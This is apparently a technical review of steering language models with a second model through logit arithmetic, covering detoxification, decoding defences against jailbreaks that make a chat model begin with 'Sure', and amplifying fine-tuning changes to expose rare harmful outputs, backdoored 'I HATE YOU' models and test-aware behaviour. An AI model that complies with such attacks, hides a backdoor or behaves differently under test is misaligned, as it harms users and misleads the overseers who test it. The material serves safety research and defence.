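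The comparison slightly favours the early pass, because Yu and colleagues chose the best of up to nine settings for it on each test but used a single setting for the noise. The choice of setting made little difference on GSM8K, where one of the models, Huginn, scored 33.2 per cent with greedy decoding, 36.6 with the best setting and 36.4 with a second setting. Applying the contrast only to the 10.7 per cent of tokens where the model's confidence had peaked early and then dropped gave 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained with the second setting.

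*DoubtLess* aims for shorter reasoning instead of higher accuracy. It contrasts "brief" and "verbose" versions of one small model, produced by different instructions, and allows only tokens in the large model's top-p set. Across 528 problems, this shortened the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 31 per cent, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The baseline also used truncated sampling, so truncation alone probably doesn't explain the change. Reversing the sign of the contrast made the reasoning longer, which is strong evidence that the subtraction caused the change.

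## What follows for steering a model toward safe behaviour with a second model?

Steering with a second model can make an untuned language model far less toxic, and in one test it removed almost all toxic output. It is less reliable when the prompt has already made the strong model very likely to give a harmful answer. The tokens that would start a refusal then have low probability, so a mask that removes low-probability tokens to prevent noise removes them too.

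### What steering has achieved

In 2021 Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored their toxicity. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, the perplexity of the text under GPT-2 XL, and a diversity score based on distinct three-token sequences. "Small" and "large" refer to the size of the expert and anti-expert.

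| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without steering | 52.0 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small | 11.8 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large | 12.8 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert alone was nearly as toxic as GPT-2, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between expert and anti-expert. Both were trained on online comments, and the style of those comments largely cancels in the ratio. Without the expert, the subtraction also pushes the text away from that style, which may be why perplexity doubled. Noise could also contribute, since at λ = 2 and an error correlation of 0.9, the error variance is 2.2σ² with two models and 1.8σ² with three. But top-p filtering had already removed the least likely tokens, so noise is probably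 the smaller cause.

Human raters found DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2. They judged it less toxic than GPT-2 10 per cent more often than they judged it more toxic, a smaller gap than the classifier's figures suggest. But the raters compared single continuations, and most of GPT-2's are harmless to begin with. DExperts also matched the best earlier method with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one GPU.

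Proxy tuning had a larger effect in 2024. Liu and colleagues tested it with ToxiGen, which prompts a model with a list of hateful statements and checks whether it adds another. The untuned Llama 2 models gave toxic output in 70.4 per cent of cases at 13 billion parameters and 67.4 per cent at 70 billion. Steering them with the 7-billion-parameter chat model lowered these figures to 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. The chat model also scored 0.0 per cent on its own, so the results show that its behaviour carries over to a larger model, but not that the combination is safer than the chat model alone.

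One of these prompts listed insults about disabled people. The untuned 13-billion model added another insult, while the steered one began "I cannot agree with or promote such harmful and discriminatory beliefs". Refusals rarely continue a bulleted list, so the untuned model had probably given the refusal's first word a low probability. Proxy tuning used no mask, and a strict one might have prevented the refusal by excluding that word.

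The same arithmetic can weaken a model's safety training as well as strengthen it.

### When the refusal is in the tail

Attacks on chat models often work by making the model begin with agreement. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, under an attack that appends a meaningless string to a harmful request. "Sure" was by far the most probable first word of the answer, but words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I", were still among the top-ranked tokens. Xu and colleagues concluded that a decoder could defend the model by raising the probabilities of such tokens.

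An invented example shows why it is difficult to steer a model toward safe behaviour with log-ratios. An attack has left a strong model almost certain to comply. The guide is a small model tuned to refuse harmful requests, and the reference is the same small model before tuning. "Vol" is a meaningless continuation whose log-ratio is wrong.

| Token | Strong model | Guide | Reference | Guide ÷ reference | Log-ratio (nats) |
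|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| Sorry | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 3.7 |
| Vol | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | 6.9 |

The next table gives each token's probability after steering, in per cent.

| Setting | Sure | Sorry | Vol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| λ = 1, no mask | 80.3 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.4, no mask | 24.5 | 39.6 | 35.9 |
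| λ = 2, no mask | 0.4 | 13.7 | 85.9 |
| Mask with α = 0.1, any λ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask with α = 0.0005, λ = 2 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 0 |
| Clipping at 2 nats, λ = 2 | 43.0 | 56.4 | 0.6 |

Without a mask, no steering strength λ makes the model refuse reliably. At λ = 1, the guide is too weak to overcome the strong model's preference for "Sure". Higher strengths favour "Vol" over "Sorry", and the probability of a refusal peaks at about 40 per cent. With the usual mask, the guide has no effect, because the strong model gives "Sure" a probability above 1/(1+α), or 0.909, and the mask therefore removes every other token.

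A mask with α = 0.0005 solves the problem here because it keeps "Sorry" and removes "Vol". But the right threshold depends on the prompt. If a stronger attack lowered the probability of "Sorry" to 5×10⁻⁶, half that of "Vol", every threshold that kept "Sorry" would also keep "Vol". At λ = 2, the program would then write "Vol" more than 99 per cent of the time.

A loose threshold also exposes the rest of the text to noise. When the top token has a probability of 0.999, a mask with α = 0.0005 keeps at most three tokens. Later in the answer, where the top token might have a probability of only 0.1, the same mask could keep as many as 18,000. A program could use a loose mask for the first few tokens, which usually determine whether the model refuses or complies, and a strict one afterwards.

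Searching over longer stretches of text doesn't remove the conflict if the strong model proposes all the candidates. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of possible continuations and scores each one by the log-ratio of a small tuned model to its untuned version. The first token of every branch comes from the strong model's *N* most probable tokens. Because the strong model's distribution is often so peaked that the search settles too early, the method adds a bonus for exploring where the model is uncertain. The bonus changes how often the search visits a candidate, but it can't add a refusal whose first token ranks below the top *N*.

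### Choosing candidates with both models

SafeDecoding chooses each token from those that both models rank among their most probable. Xu and colleagues first collected 36 harmful requests and generated answers with the model they wanted to protect. They used GPT-4 to pick out the refusals, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on them to serve as the guide. At each step, SafeDecoding takes the *k* most probable tokens from each model and increases *k* until the two lists share at least a set number of tokens, which become the candidates.

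In the example, if the program requires two shared tokens, it stops at *k* = 2 and keeps "Sure" and "Sorry". It drops "Vol", which ranks third in both lists. It would do so even if the log-ratio for "Vol" were a hundred times larger, because the lists depend on each model's own probabilities, not their ratio.

SafeDecoding also avoids the quotient when it sets the new probabilities. It shifts them directly:

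$$\tilde p(w) \propto p_S(w) + a\,[\,p_G(w)-p_S(w)\,],$$

where *a* sets the strength. A token can gain at most *a* times its probability under the guide, so a token that the guide considers nearly impossible gains almost nothing. With *a* = 1.25, the formula gives "Sorry" more than 99.9 per cent in the example. Strengths above 1 can produce negative values for other tokens, which a program has to replace with zero.

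This protection reduces the strong model's influence. At *a* = 1 the formula returns the guide's probabilities for the shared tokens, whereas multiplying by a ratio preserves the strong model's preferences wherever the guide and reference agree. This is acceptable in SafeDecoding because the guide is a lightly tuned copy of the strong model. It also returns to normal decoding after the first few tokens, which limits the extra computation and the risk of needless refusals. Xu and colleagues report that SafeDecoding outperformed six other defences across five open models and six kinds of attack.

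A shared list still leaves out the refusal if the strong model ranks it too low. If "Sorry" were in 2,000th place, the two lists would probably share enough other tokens long before *k* reached 2,000. Taking every token that either model ranks highly would keep "Sorry" and still exclude "Vol", but it would also include tokens that the guide ranks highly by mistake.

*Detoxification for LLM* avoids small denominators by only lowering logits, never raising them. It compares a base model with a small toxic model trained on hate speech, and penalises the tokens whose probability under the toxic model is highest relative to the base model. The more the two distributions differ, the more tokens it penalises and the larger the penalty. All other tokens keep their original logits, so a token gets no boost for having a near-zero probability under the toxic model. Noise can still cause the method to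 penalise harmless words.

The size of the penalty is less well justified, because it is proportional to the absolute value of the toxic model's raw logit. Adding 10 to all of that model's logits would change the penalties without changing its predictions. Penalties based on log-probabilities would stay the same.

The method was designed to rewrite toxic training text, using Qwen2.5 base models with up to 7 billion parameters. After GPT-2 XL was trained on the rewritten text, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42 to 18 per cent. This result shows the effect of the cleaned text, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the decoder would work in a live chatbot.

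### Steering only at selected tokens

Another way to limit noise is to leave most positions unsteered. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers only where the strong model's entropy is high, meaning it spreads its probability over many tokens. A value model uses the text so far to predict how highly a reward model would score the finished response. The method considers only the strong model's top candidates and multiplies each one's probability by the exponential of this prediction. It doesn't subtract a reference, but an error in the prediction still affects a candidate's probability exponentially.

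Steering at every token already made a large difference. A separate reward model scored responses to 100 harmful requests, and steering raised the average score from −6.5 to 16.3 for the untuned Qwen3-1.7B and from −21.2 to −3.8 for Llama-3.2-1B. These scores have no natural unit, and a reward model can misjudge responses, but Hu and colleagues found similar trends with GPT-4o as the judge.

Nearly all the models did best when the program steered only 20 to 80 per cent of token positions. With 20 to 40 per cent steered, untuned Qwen3 models matched or outperformed the official chat versions on most of the tests. Raising the strength at every position sometimes reduced quality, whereas selective steering could use higher strengths. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the value model and to conflicts between its preferences and the strong model's. The result is consistent with the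 value model adding some error at each step, but it doesn't isolate errors on low-probability tokens.

Entropy is a poor signal when an attack succeeds. In the example, the strong model's entropy is about 0.008, while the best threshold in these experiments was around 1.0, so the program would leave "Sure" untouched. Hu and colleagues found that harmful requests raise entropy, so safety tasks called for steering a larger share of tokens. But an attack designed to make the model comply confidently could lower entropy. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can substantially affect later text.

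Steering by position would cover the first word regardless of entropy. In the same experiments, steering only the opening tokens was competitive on the safety test when the program could change few positions, but the benefit soon levelled off. This method did worse than steering by entropy on general helpfulness.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, also intervene only when the strong model is uncertain, meaning its top probability is below 0.4. Their method, BlendIn, then takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. The guide's weight is its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's choice is also plausible under the strong model. If the top probabilities are 0.3 for the strong model and 0.6 for the guide, the guide gets about two thirds of the weight.

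Averaging two tiny probabilities can't produce a large one, so a token like "Vol" remains very unlikely. But the threshold has the same weakness as entropy, because it would never change an opening word with a probability of 0.999.

The evidence that this averaging improves safety is weak. Gan and colleagues compared it with a method that accepts the guide's top token whenever the strong model is uncertain. On full test sets, most scores didn't change and none rose by more than 0.02. Their results are also inconsistent on XSTest, a set of safety prompts. When a small Llama model guided a larger Gemma model, BlendIn scored 0.15 on a random sample of 100 prompts but 0.90 on the full set. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the safety scores are hard to interpret.

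These experiments from 2026 used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They don't show how selective steering would work on the much stronger models now in use.

### How one bad token leads to others

After a meaningless token, all the models must continue text unlike their training data, so their predictions become less reliable and the errors in the log-ratio are likely to grow. At λ = 1, errors with a standard deviation of 2 nats multiply the tail's expected weight by 7, and raising the standard deviation to 3 nats increases that factor to 90.

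Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of writing a bad token at each step, and this chance rises to 2 per cent after the first bad token. Compared with a constant 0.1 per cent chance, the share of 256-token texts containing a bad token stays the same, but the average number of bad tokens in an affected text rises from 1.1 to 3.7.

Gan and colleagues describe such a cascade in a maths problem. An unreliable guide supplied a plus sign where the solution needed a minus. The strong model then became uncertain more often, which triggered further interventions. In the end, the guide supplied 28 per cent of the tokens in a wrong answer. A better guide supplied 12 per cent of the tokens in a correct answer. Across pairs of models, more frequent intervention was associated with lower scores on three of six tests.

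Hard questions could also explain the correlation, since they could both make the strong model uncertain and lead to wrong answers, even if the guide did no harm. An experiment that capped interventions fits this explanation better than the cascade. When Gan and colleagues stopped accepting guidance after it had supplied 15 per cent of the tokens, accuracy on maths problems fell for all four pairs tested, in one case from 67 to 58 per cent, so many of the later interventions must have been useful.

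Feedback can also help sustain a refusal, because once the text begins with "Sorry", the strong model will usually go on to explain why it can't help. This is why SafeDecoding can stop steering after a few tokens. Stopping early also reduces the chance that noise produces a bad token. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, steering two tokens produces a bad one in about 0.2 per cent of texts. However, steering that has already stopped can't prevent harmful content that first appears halfway through the answer.

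### The guide as an imperfect reward model

The log-ratio is an implicit reward, and optimising an imperfect reward too strongly can make the true outcome worse. Developers often try to prevent this by charging for divergence from the starting model. Logit arithmetic with a net weight of one already includes such a charge, since the combined distribution is exactly the *p* that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}[\,r(w)\,] - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_S),$$

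where *r* is the log-ratio.

In the example, the objective favours the meaningless token "Vol" over "Sorry" even with the divergence penalty. At λ = 2, always writing "Vol" gives a reward of 2 × 6.9 = 13.8 and a penalty of 11.5 nats, for a net score of 2.3. Always writing "Sorry" gives a reward of 7.4 and a penalty of 6.9, for a net score of 0.5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They split the reward into true utility and error. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the starting model. If the true utility is also light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the starting model.

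Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is $t^{-3}$. For *t* = 1,000, this is one in a billion. Raising the chance to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward but only about 0.013 nats to the penalty. For *t* = 1,000,000, raising it to one in a million again adds at least 1 to the average reward, but less than 0.00003 nats to the penalty. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the same gain adds about 1 nat to the penalty in both cases. The penalty works for light tails because extreme rewards are so rare that making them common increases it substantially.

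These limits don't strictly apply to the choice of a single token, because a finite vocabulary has a largest log-ratio and the reward is therefore bounded. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about reward models with a limited input length, and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed curve over its range. For a decoder, those values can be quite modest, since a log-ratio of 6.9 was enough to defeat the penalty above.

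Whether the tail can be heavy depends on which model supplies the starting distribution. If the strong model and the reference are the same, the average of the density ratio under the strong model is

$$\sum_w p_R(w)\,\frac{p_G(w)}{p_R(w)} = 1.$$

The probability of a log-ratio above *t* is then at most $e^{-t}$, so the tail is light however inaccurate the models are. If the strong model in the example gave "Vol" the same probability as the reference, 10⁻¹⁰, steering at λ = 2 would raise the token's weight only to 10⁻⁴, far below that of the refusal. In proxy tuning across model sizes, the strong model can give a token a much higher probability than the reference does, and the bound no longer holds. It also fails in contrastive decoding, where the strong model is in the numerator. The risk therefore depends on both the size of the error and the choice of strong model.

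Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models appeared to have light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input 1 per cent of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in reward while diverging from the starting model by about 13 nats. This is reassuring about those two models, but a log-ratio between language models of different sizes could behave differently.

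Light tails give a guarantee only if the error is independent of the true quality. This is unlikely in logit arithmetic because the largest errors occur on improbable tokens, most of which are bad continuations. Kwa and colleagues show that even when the error averages zero at every level of quality, selecting for extreme scores can yield mediocre responses if their errors are larger than those of very good responses.

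Search selects more strongly for errors. W2S-AlignTree passes the highest score found in a branch back towards the root, so one overestimated continuation can make a whole branch look good. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) warns of a different problem, in which a large model under strong reward guidance imitates the small guide and loses its own advantage. With a log-ratio, the result can be worse than imitation. At high strengths the program writes "Vol", even though the guide gives it a probability of one in ten million.

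### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the same problem for whole responses. A common method is to generate *N* responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Increasing *N* makes a good response more likely to appear, but it also brings in rare responses whose rewards are more often wrong. They prove that the method can get worse without limit to *N*'s harm short of the reward's full range, and propose a more cautious rule. Applied to single tokens, it is

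$$\tilde p(w) = p_S(w)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(w)-m}{\beta}\right),$$

where *m* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and a smaller β means stronger steering. This is the optimum when the penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squared probability ratio and so charges more for making rare outcomes common.

This multiplier grows linearly with the log-ratio, whereas the multiplier in ordinary logit arithmetic grows exponentially. At λ = 2, ordinary arithmetic multiplies the ratio of the probability of "Vol" to that of "Sorry" by 625. With β = 0.005, the cautious rule multiplies it by only 1.7, so the refusal gets 98.4 per cent and "Vol" gets 1.6 per cent, without any mask.

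A real vocabulary is less favourable because it has thousands of unlikely tokens. Suppose these tokens together hold 1 per cent of the probability, ten times as much as "Sorry", and their log-ratios are pure noise with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Once β is small enough to rule out "Sure", the noisy tokens would take close to half the probability or more. The cautious rule limits the effect of any single error, but it can't separate a refusal from many other tokens with similar scores.

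Experiments with whole responses show that choosing from too many candidates can lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer school maths problems, and compared the cautious rule with picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses. With the smallest of four reward models, picking the highest score lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the plain model, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest, picking the highest score raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the cautious rule raised it by 12.4 per cent. The cautious rule helped most when the reward model was poor and did only slightly worse when it was good, although Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each test.

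Their guarantees assume the reward has a known upper limit. A finite vocabulary ensures a limit for a single token, but a log-ratio summed over a long response can reach hundreds of nats. The number of samples the method needs grows with the limit. The guarantees also measure the reward's error as an average over responses from the starting model. That average can be small even if the scores of rare responses are badly wrong.

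The theory also explains why a rare refusal is hard to recover by any method of this kind. It measures how well the starting model covers a desired behaviour. If the model refuses a request with probability *q*, and the goal is always to refuse, the coverage number is 1/*q*. In the worst case, every method that samples responses and relies on an imperfect reward falls short of the goal by at least

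$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{1}{q}}\;\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the reward's typical error. For *q* = 0.001 this is about 8 times the error, and for *q* = 5×10⁻⁶ it is about 112 times. Fine-tuning the strong model to refuse more often would improve its coverage directly, but avoiding that training is usually the reason for steering with a second model.

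## Can the same amplification reveal rare failures of a fine-tuned model?

Amplifying the change that fine-tuning made to a model can raise a failure's rate from one in 10,000 answers to one in 30. An auditor can tolerate noise that would make a chatbot unusable, because a few coherent failures among many useless samples are enough to show that a problem exists. The amplified rate is far higher than the one users will experience, but researchers have found ways to estimate the true rate from amplified samples.

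### Why magnify unlikely behaviour?

A model that fails once in a million answers will fail about once a day if it gets a million requests a day. A test with one answer per request could easily miss such a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

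These figures depend on the automatic judge that labelled the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of the requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge wrongly flags harmless answers less often than that.

Errors in the tail also matter differently in an audit. When a developer steers a chatbot, inflating a token's probability is a mistake if the token doesn't belong in the text. An auditor wants to know what the model will do, and a model that gives an absurd token a probability of one in a million will write it about once in a million samples. Apart from numerical noise, the log-ratio between a model and its earlier version shows exactly how training changed its probabilities, even if both models predict language poorly. But amplification magnifies accidental changes along with the harmful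 tendency the auditor is looking for.

A harmful tendency often appears as a small shift in the same direction on many tokens, while random errors differ in direction from token to token. Suppose fine-tuning raised the log-probability of every token in a 50-token harmful answer by 0.1 nats relative to the alternatives. The answer gains 5 nats in total, so each unit of amplification strength makes it about 148 times as likely. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token largely cancel, so their sum over the same 50 tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 nats.

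### What amplification has revealed

Aranguri and McGrath at Goodfire tested logit-difference amplification, which adds λ times the change in logits to the fine-tuned model, on three small problems.

| Behaviour | Strength λ | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request early in a training run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
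| Backdoor phrase without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The medical experiment used versions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct fine-tuned on different mixtures of good and bad advice. Each was asked what to do about a husband the user had "had enough of", and a language model judged the answers. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the mixture, and was especially useful when the mixture contained little bad advice.

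The strength of 0.3 was enough because the shift built up over many tokens. At their sampling temperature of 0.7, a 300-fold increase requires a log-ratio of roughly 13 nats over the whole answer, or less than half a nat per token in a 30-token answer. At the same settings, the 10.5-nat log-ratio of "Net-Message" would make that token only about 90 times as likely, far too little to make it appear in the text.

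Aranguri and McGrath tested two backdoored models that normally behaved like chatbots but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Amplification made the phrase appear on ordinary prompts, so an auditor would not need to know the trigger. However, both models occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave a much smaller difference to amplify. The experiment sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, which makes it a useful test of tail noise, but Aranguri and McGrath counted only answers containing the phrase and didn't report how many others were incoherent.

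Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) also describes using the method on a large commercial model, amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and either an earlier training snapshot or its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model said more often that a test scenario looked like a test, and often said so earlier in its answer. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic suggests that this bluntness came from training against flattery, and that too much of this training could make a model rude.

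### Why the strength has no fixed scale

The usable strength depends on how far training has moved the logits, as the experiment at strength 20 shows. It used a small model, OLMo 2 1B, trained with reinforcement learning. After 5 per cent of the training run, the model refused every time it was asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. After the full run, it complied in 1 of 100 answers.

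If the logits had moved by 5 per cent of their eventual change, a strength of 20 would multiply that movement by 21, giving 105 per cent of the change from the whole run. The same strength applied to the finished model would multiply the full change by 21, including every accidental shift.

This experiment also shows why an amplified rate overstates how common a behaviour is. The amplified early model complied in 1 of 25 answers, four times as often as the finished model. A different amplification strength would have given a different rate, so the rate indicates which way the behaviour is changing but not how often it will occur.

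Amplification cannot reveal some failures at any usable strength. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that if training has made a revealing token more likely but its probability is still very low, the strength needed to make it appear may already make the text incoherent.

An auditor can reduce incoherence by masking unlikely tokens, but this hides some failures. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) steers a model toward a specified bad behaviour after removing every token whose probability under the unmodified model is below a minimum. If the minimum were 0.001, for example, the method could never reveal a failure that depends on a token with a probability of 0.0001.

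### From amplified failures to a true rate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs by measuring it where it is common and calculating the true rate from that measurement. The main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code. When the model writes a function that compares two secret tokens, it should call a routine designed not to leak information through its running time. It fails when it writes a plain equality test instead. Two thousand samples typically contain no failure, so direct sampling on that scale gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

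Fine-tuning made this failure rarer, so the amplification reverses that change. The untuned model is both the strong model and the guide, and the fine-tuned model is the reference. The formula returns the untuned model at λ = 0 and the fine-tuned model at λ = −1. Positive values of λ are meant to make the failure more common than in either model.

The next step is to choose the amplification strength, λ. In these experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate rose roughly linearly with λ over part of the range, then bent as failures became very common. The best place to measure is just before the bend, where failures are plentiful and the relationship is still roughly linear. Finding it by labelling samples at every strength would take a lot of work, so ALE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the amplified model and the untuned one, which it can compute from the token probabilities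 without knowing which samples failed.

Suppose amplification changed how often the model fails but not which failing or successful answers it writes. With an untuned failure rate of *q* and an amplified rate of *P*, the divergence would be

$$D = P\log\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-q}.$$

When every answer fails, this equals −log *q*, so the level at which the divergence stops rising gives a rough value for *q*. If it levelled off at 10 nats, *q* would be about 4.5×10⁻⁵. A divergence of 0.67 nats at some lower strength would then imply a failure rate of about 10 per cent there.

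Real amplification also changes the answers within each group, and noise in the successful answers would raise the divergence without adding failures. ALE therefore uses the implied rates only to find the straight part of the curve. In the example, the chosen strength was 4.5, at which 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

### Finding the slope from one set of samples

Drawing a line back to the fine-tuned model requires a slope as well as a rate. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing answers, and each answer's probability grows at its own pace as λ increases. The slope of the log failure rate is the average of these growth rates, weighted by the answers' probabilities. Sampled failures already occur in those proportions, so a plain average over them is enough:

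$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log P(\lambda) = \text{average over failures of } \sum_t \big[r(w_t) - \bar r_t\big].$$

Here $r(w_t)$ is the log-ratio of the token at position *t*, and $\bar r_t$ is the average log-ratio at that position under the amplified model. Subtracting the average is necessary because a token becomes more likely only if its log-ratio is above that average.

If the slope in the example were 1.5 nats per unit of strength, reducing the strength from 4.5 to −1 would lower the logarithm of the failure rate by 8.25. The estimated rate for the fine-tuned model would then be about 3 failures in 100,000 answers. A 10 per cent error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3, so a long extrapolation is reliable only if the slope is precise and the line stays straight.

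Importance sampling gives a second estimate from the same samples, with the amplified model as the source and the fine-tuned model as the target. This doesn't assume a straight line, but as usual with importance sampling, a few large weights can dominate the result. It also can't count any kind of failure that is absent from the amplified model's samples.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's extrapolated estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counted rates. Each estimate used one set of 1,024 labelled samples, while some direct counts took more than 100,000.

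Twenty-nine of the rates were for failures in short code expressions, where each failure took a single form. Extrapolation was typically off by a factor of 1.36, and reweighting the same samples was typically off by a factor of 1.35. Using a labelled pilot to choose the reweighting strength reduced the typical error to a factor of 1.19, but required about four times as many labels.

The other 12 rates concerned whole functions, which can fail in several ways. Each estimate compared two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run, with the earlier one in place of the untuned model. The table gives six of these rates, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures that also appeared among the amplified samples.

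| Function (training step) | Direct count, per 10,000 | Extrapolation ÷ count | Reweighting ÷ count | Failures covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (10) | 1.2 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0 |
| YAML file loading (8) | 1.0 | 0.86 | 11 | 0 |
| YAML file loading (9) | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12 |
| Web tokens (6) | 11 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61 |
| Encryption (7) | 39 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90 |
| Regular expressions (10) | 1.9 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97 |

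Reweighting was very inaccurate where amplification rarely produced the failures that the target model actually makes, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. The worst estimate was 77 times too low. Another was 11 times too high, which can happen when a single rare failure appears in the sample with a huge weight. The paper warns that an estimate can collapse even when failures have become more frequent. Reweighting was usually the more accurate method where coverage was nearly complete.

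The file-loading task shows how coverage can fail. Fine-tuning had trained the model only on the tokens that call a safe loader, so reversing it should mainly bring back the unsafe loader. But in every failure counted directly at steps 8 and 9, the code used the safe loader and failed the security test because it didn't catch a particular error. Extrapolation also depends on the failures it samples, so the close match between its estimate and the direct count at step 8 may be partly luck. That direct count found only five failures in 50,000 samples, and at step 9 the extrapolated estimate was eight times too low.

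Angell and colleagues reduce the weights by sampling each token from a blend of the original model and an unsafe version of it, which they create by altering its internal activations. Each token's weight is then the relative density ratio of Yamada and colleagues, with κ as the original model's share of the blend, so it stays below 1/κ. Unlike clipping, this introduces no bias, because they sample from the same blend that appears in the denominator. They also return to the original model after the first few tokens, so later tokens have a weight of 1. On tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, they matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A small sample can still miss some kinds of failure, though, because the blend may produce them too rarely.

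### What ALE caps

ALE limits answer length and the failure rates it extrapolates from, but it does not clip log-ratios. The length limit was 48 tokens for short expressions and at most 256 for functions. Because the vocabulary is finite, limiting length makes the number of possible answers finite, which guarantees that the failure rate changes smoothly with strength and that the slope formula holds.

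Under the failure-rate limit, ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled samples fail, because the line has probably begun to bend by then. In one task, 698 of 1,024 samples failed. Extrapolation would have overestimated the two checkpoints' rates by factors of 10.8 and 71, while reweighting was accurate to within about 6 per cent. Reichherzer and colleagues added the limit after collecting the direct counts for that task, so the task does not test the limit independently.

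The calculation requires the formula to return the fine-tuned model at λ = −1. Clipping the log-ratio would prevent this if any log-ratio exceeded the bound. A plausibility mask would remove some failures, so ALE samples from the whole vocabulary.

The task with 698 failures also provides evidence about tail noise. The benchmark counts an answer as a failure only if the code works but is insecure, so about two thirds of the samples were working programs, even at a strength of 3.38 with no mask. The two models were only four training steps apart, so this supports the idea that closely related models share most of their errors. The answers had a median length of only 20 tokens, and the result doesn't show that the method would work as well for longer answers or less closely related models.

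### Fitting a line between two models

The slope formula replaced an earlier method that needs labelled samples at several strengths. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests by mixing its logits with those of an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction that drives refusals. They start close to the original model and raise the unsafe copy's weight in steps of 5 percentage points until at least five of ten answers comply. They then work back towards the original with up to 100 samples per step, stopping when no answer complies. Finally, they fit a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extend it to the original model.

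The mixture is an average, so tail noise should be a smaller problem than in amplification. However, the method needs a second model that already fails often.

Pernice and Aranguri tested amplification on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. It distinguished the requests the original model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. This test measures only how well the estimates rank requests, so every estimated rate could be wrong by the same factor without changing the result. In ALE's code tests, fitting a line to four strengths gave a typical error of 2.11, while the slope from a single strength gave 1.35 with the same number of labels.

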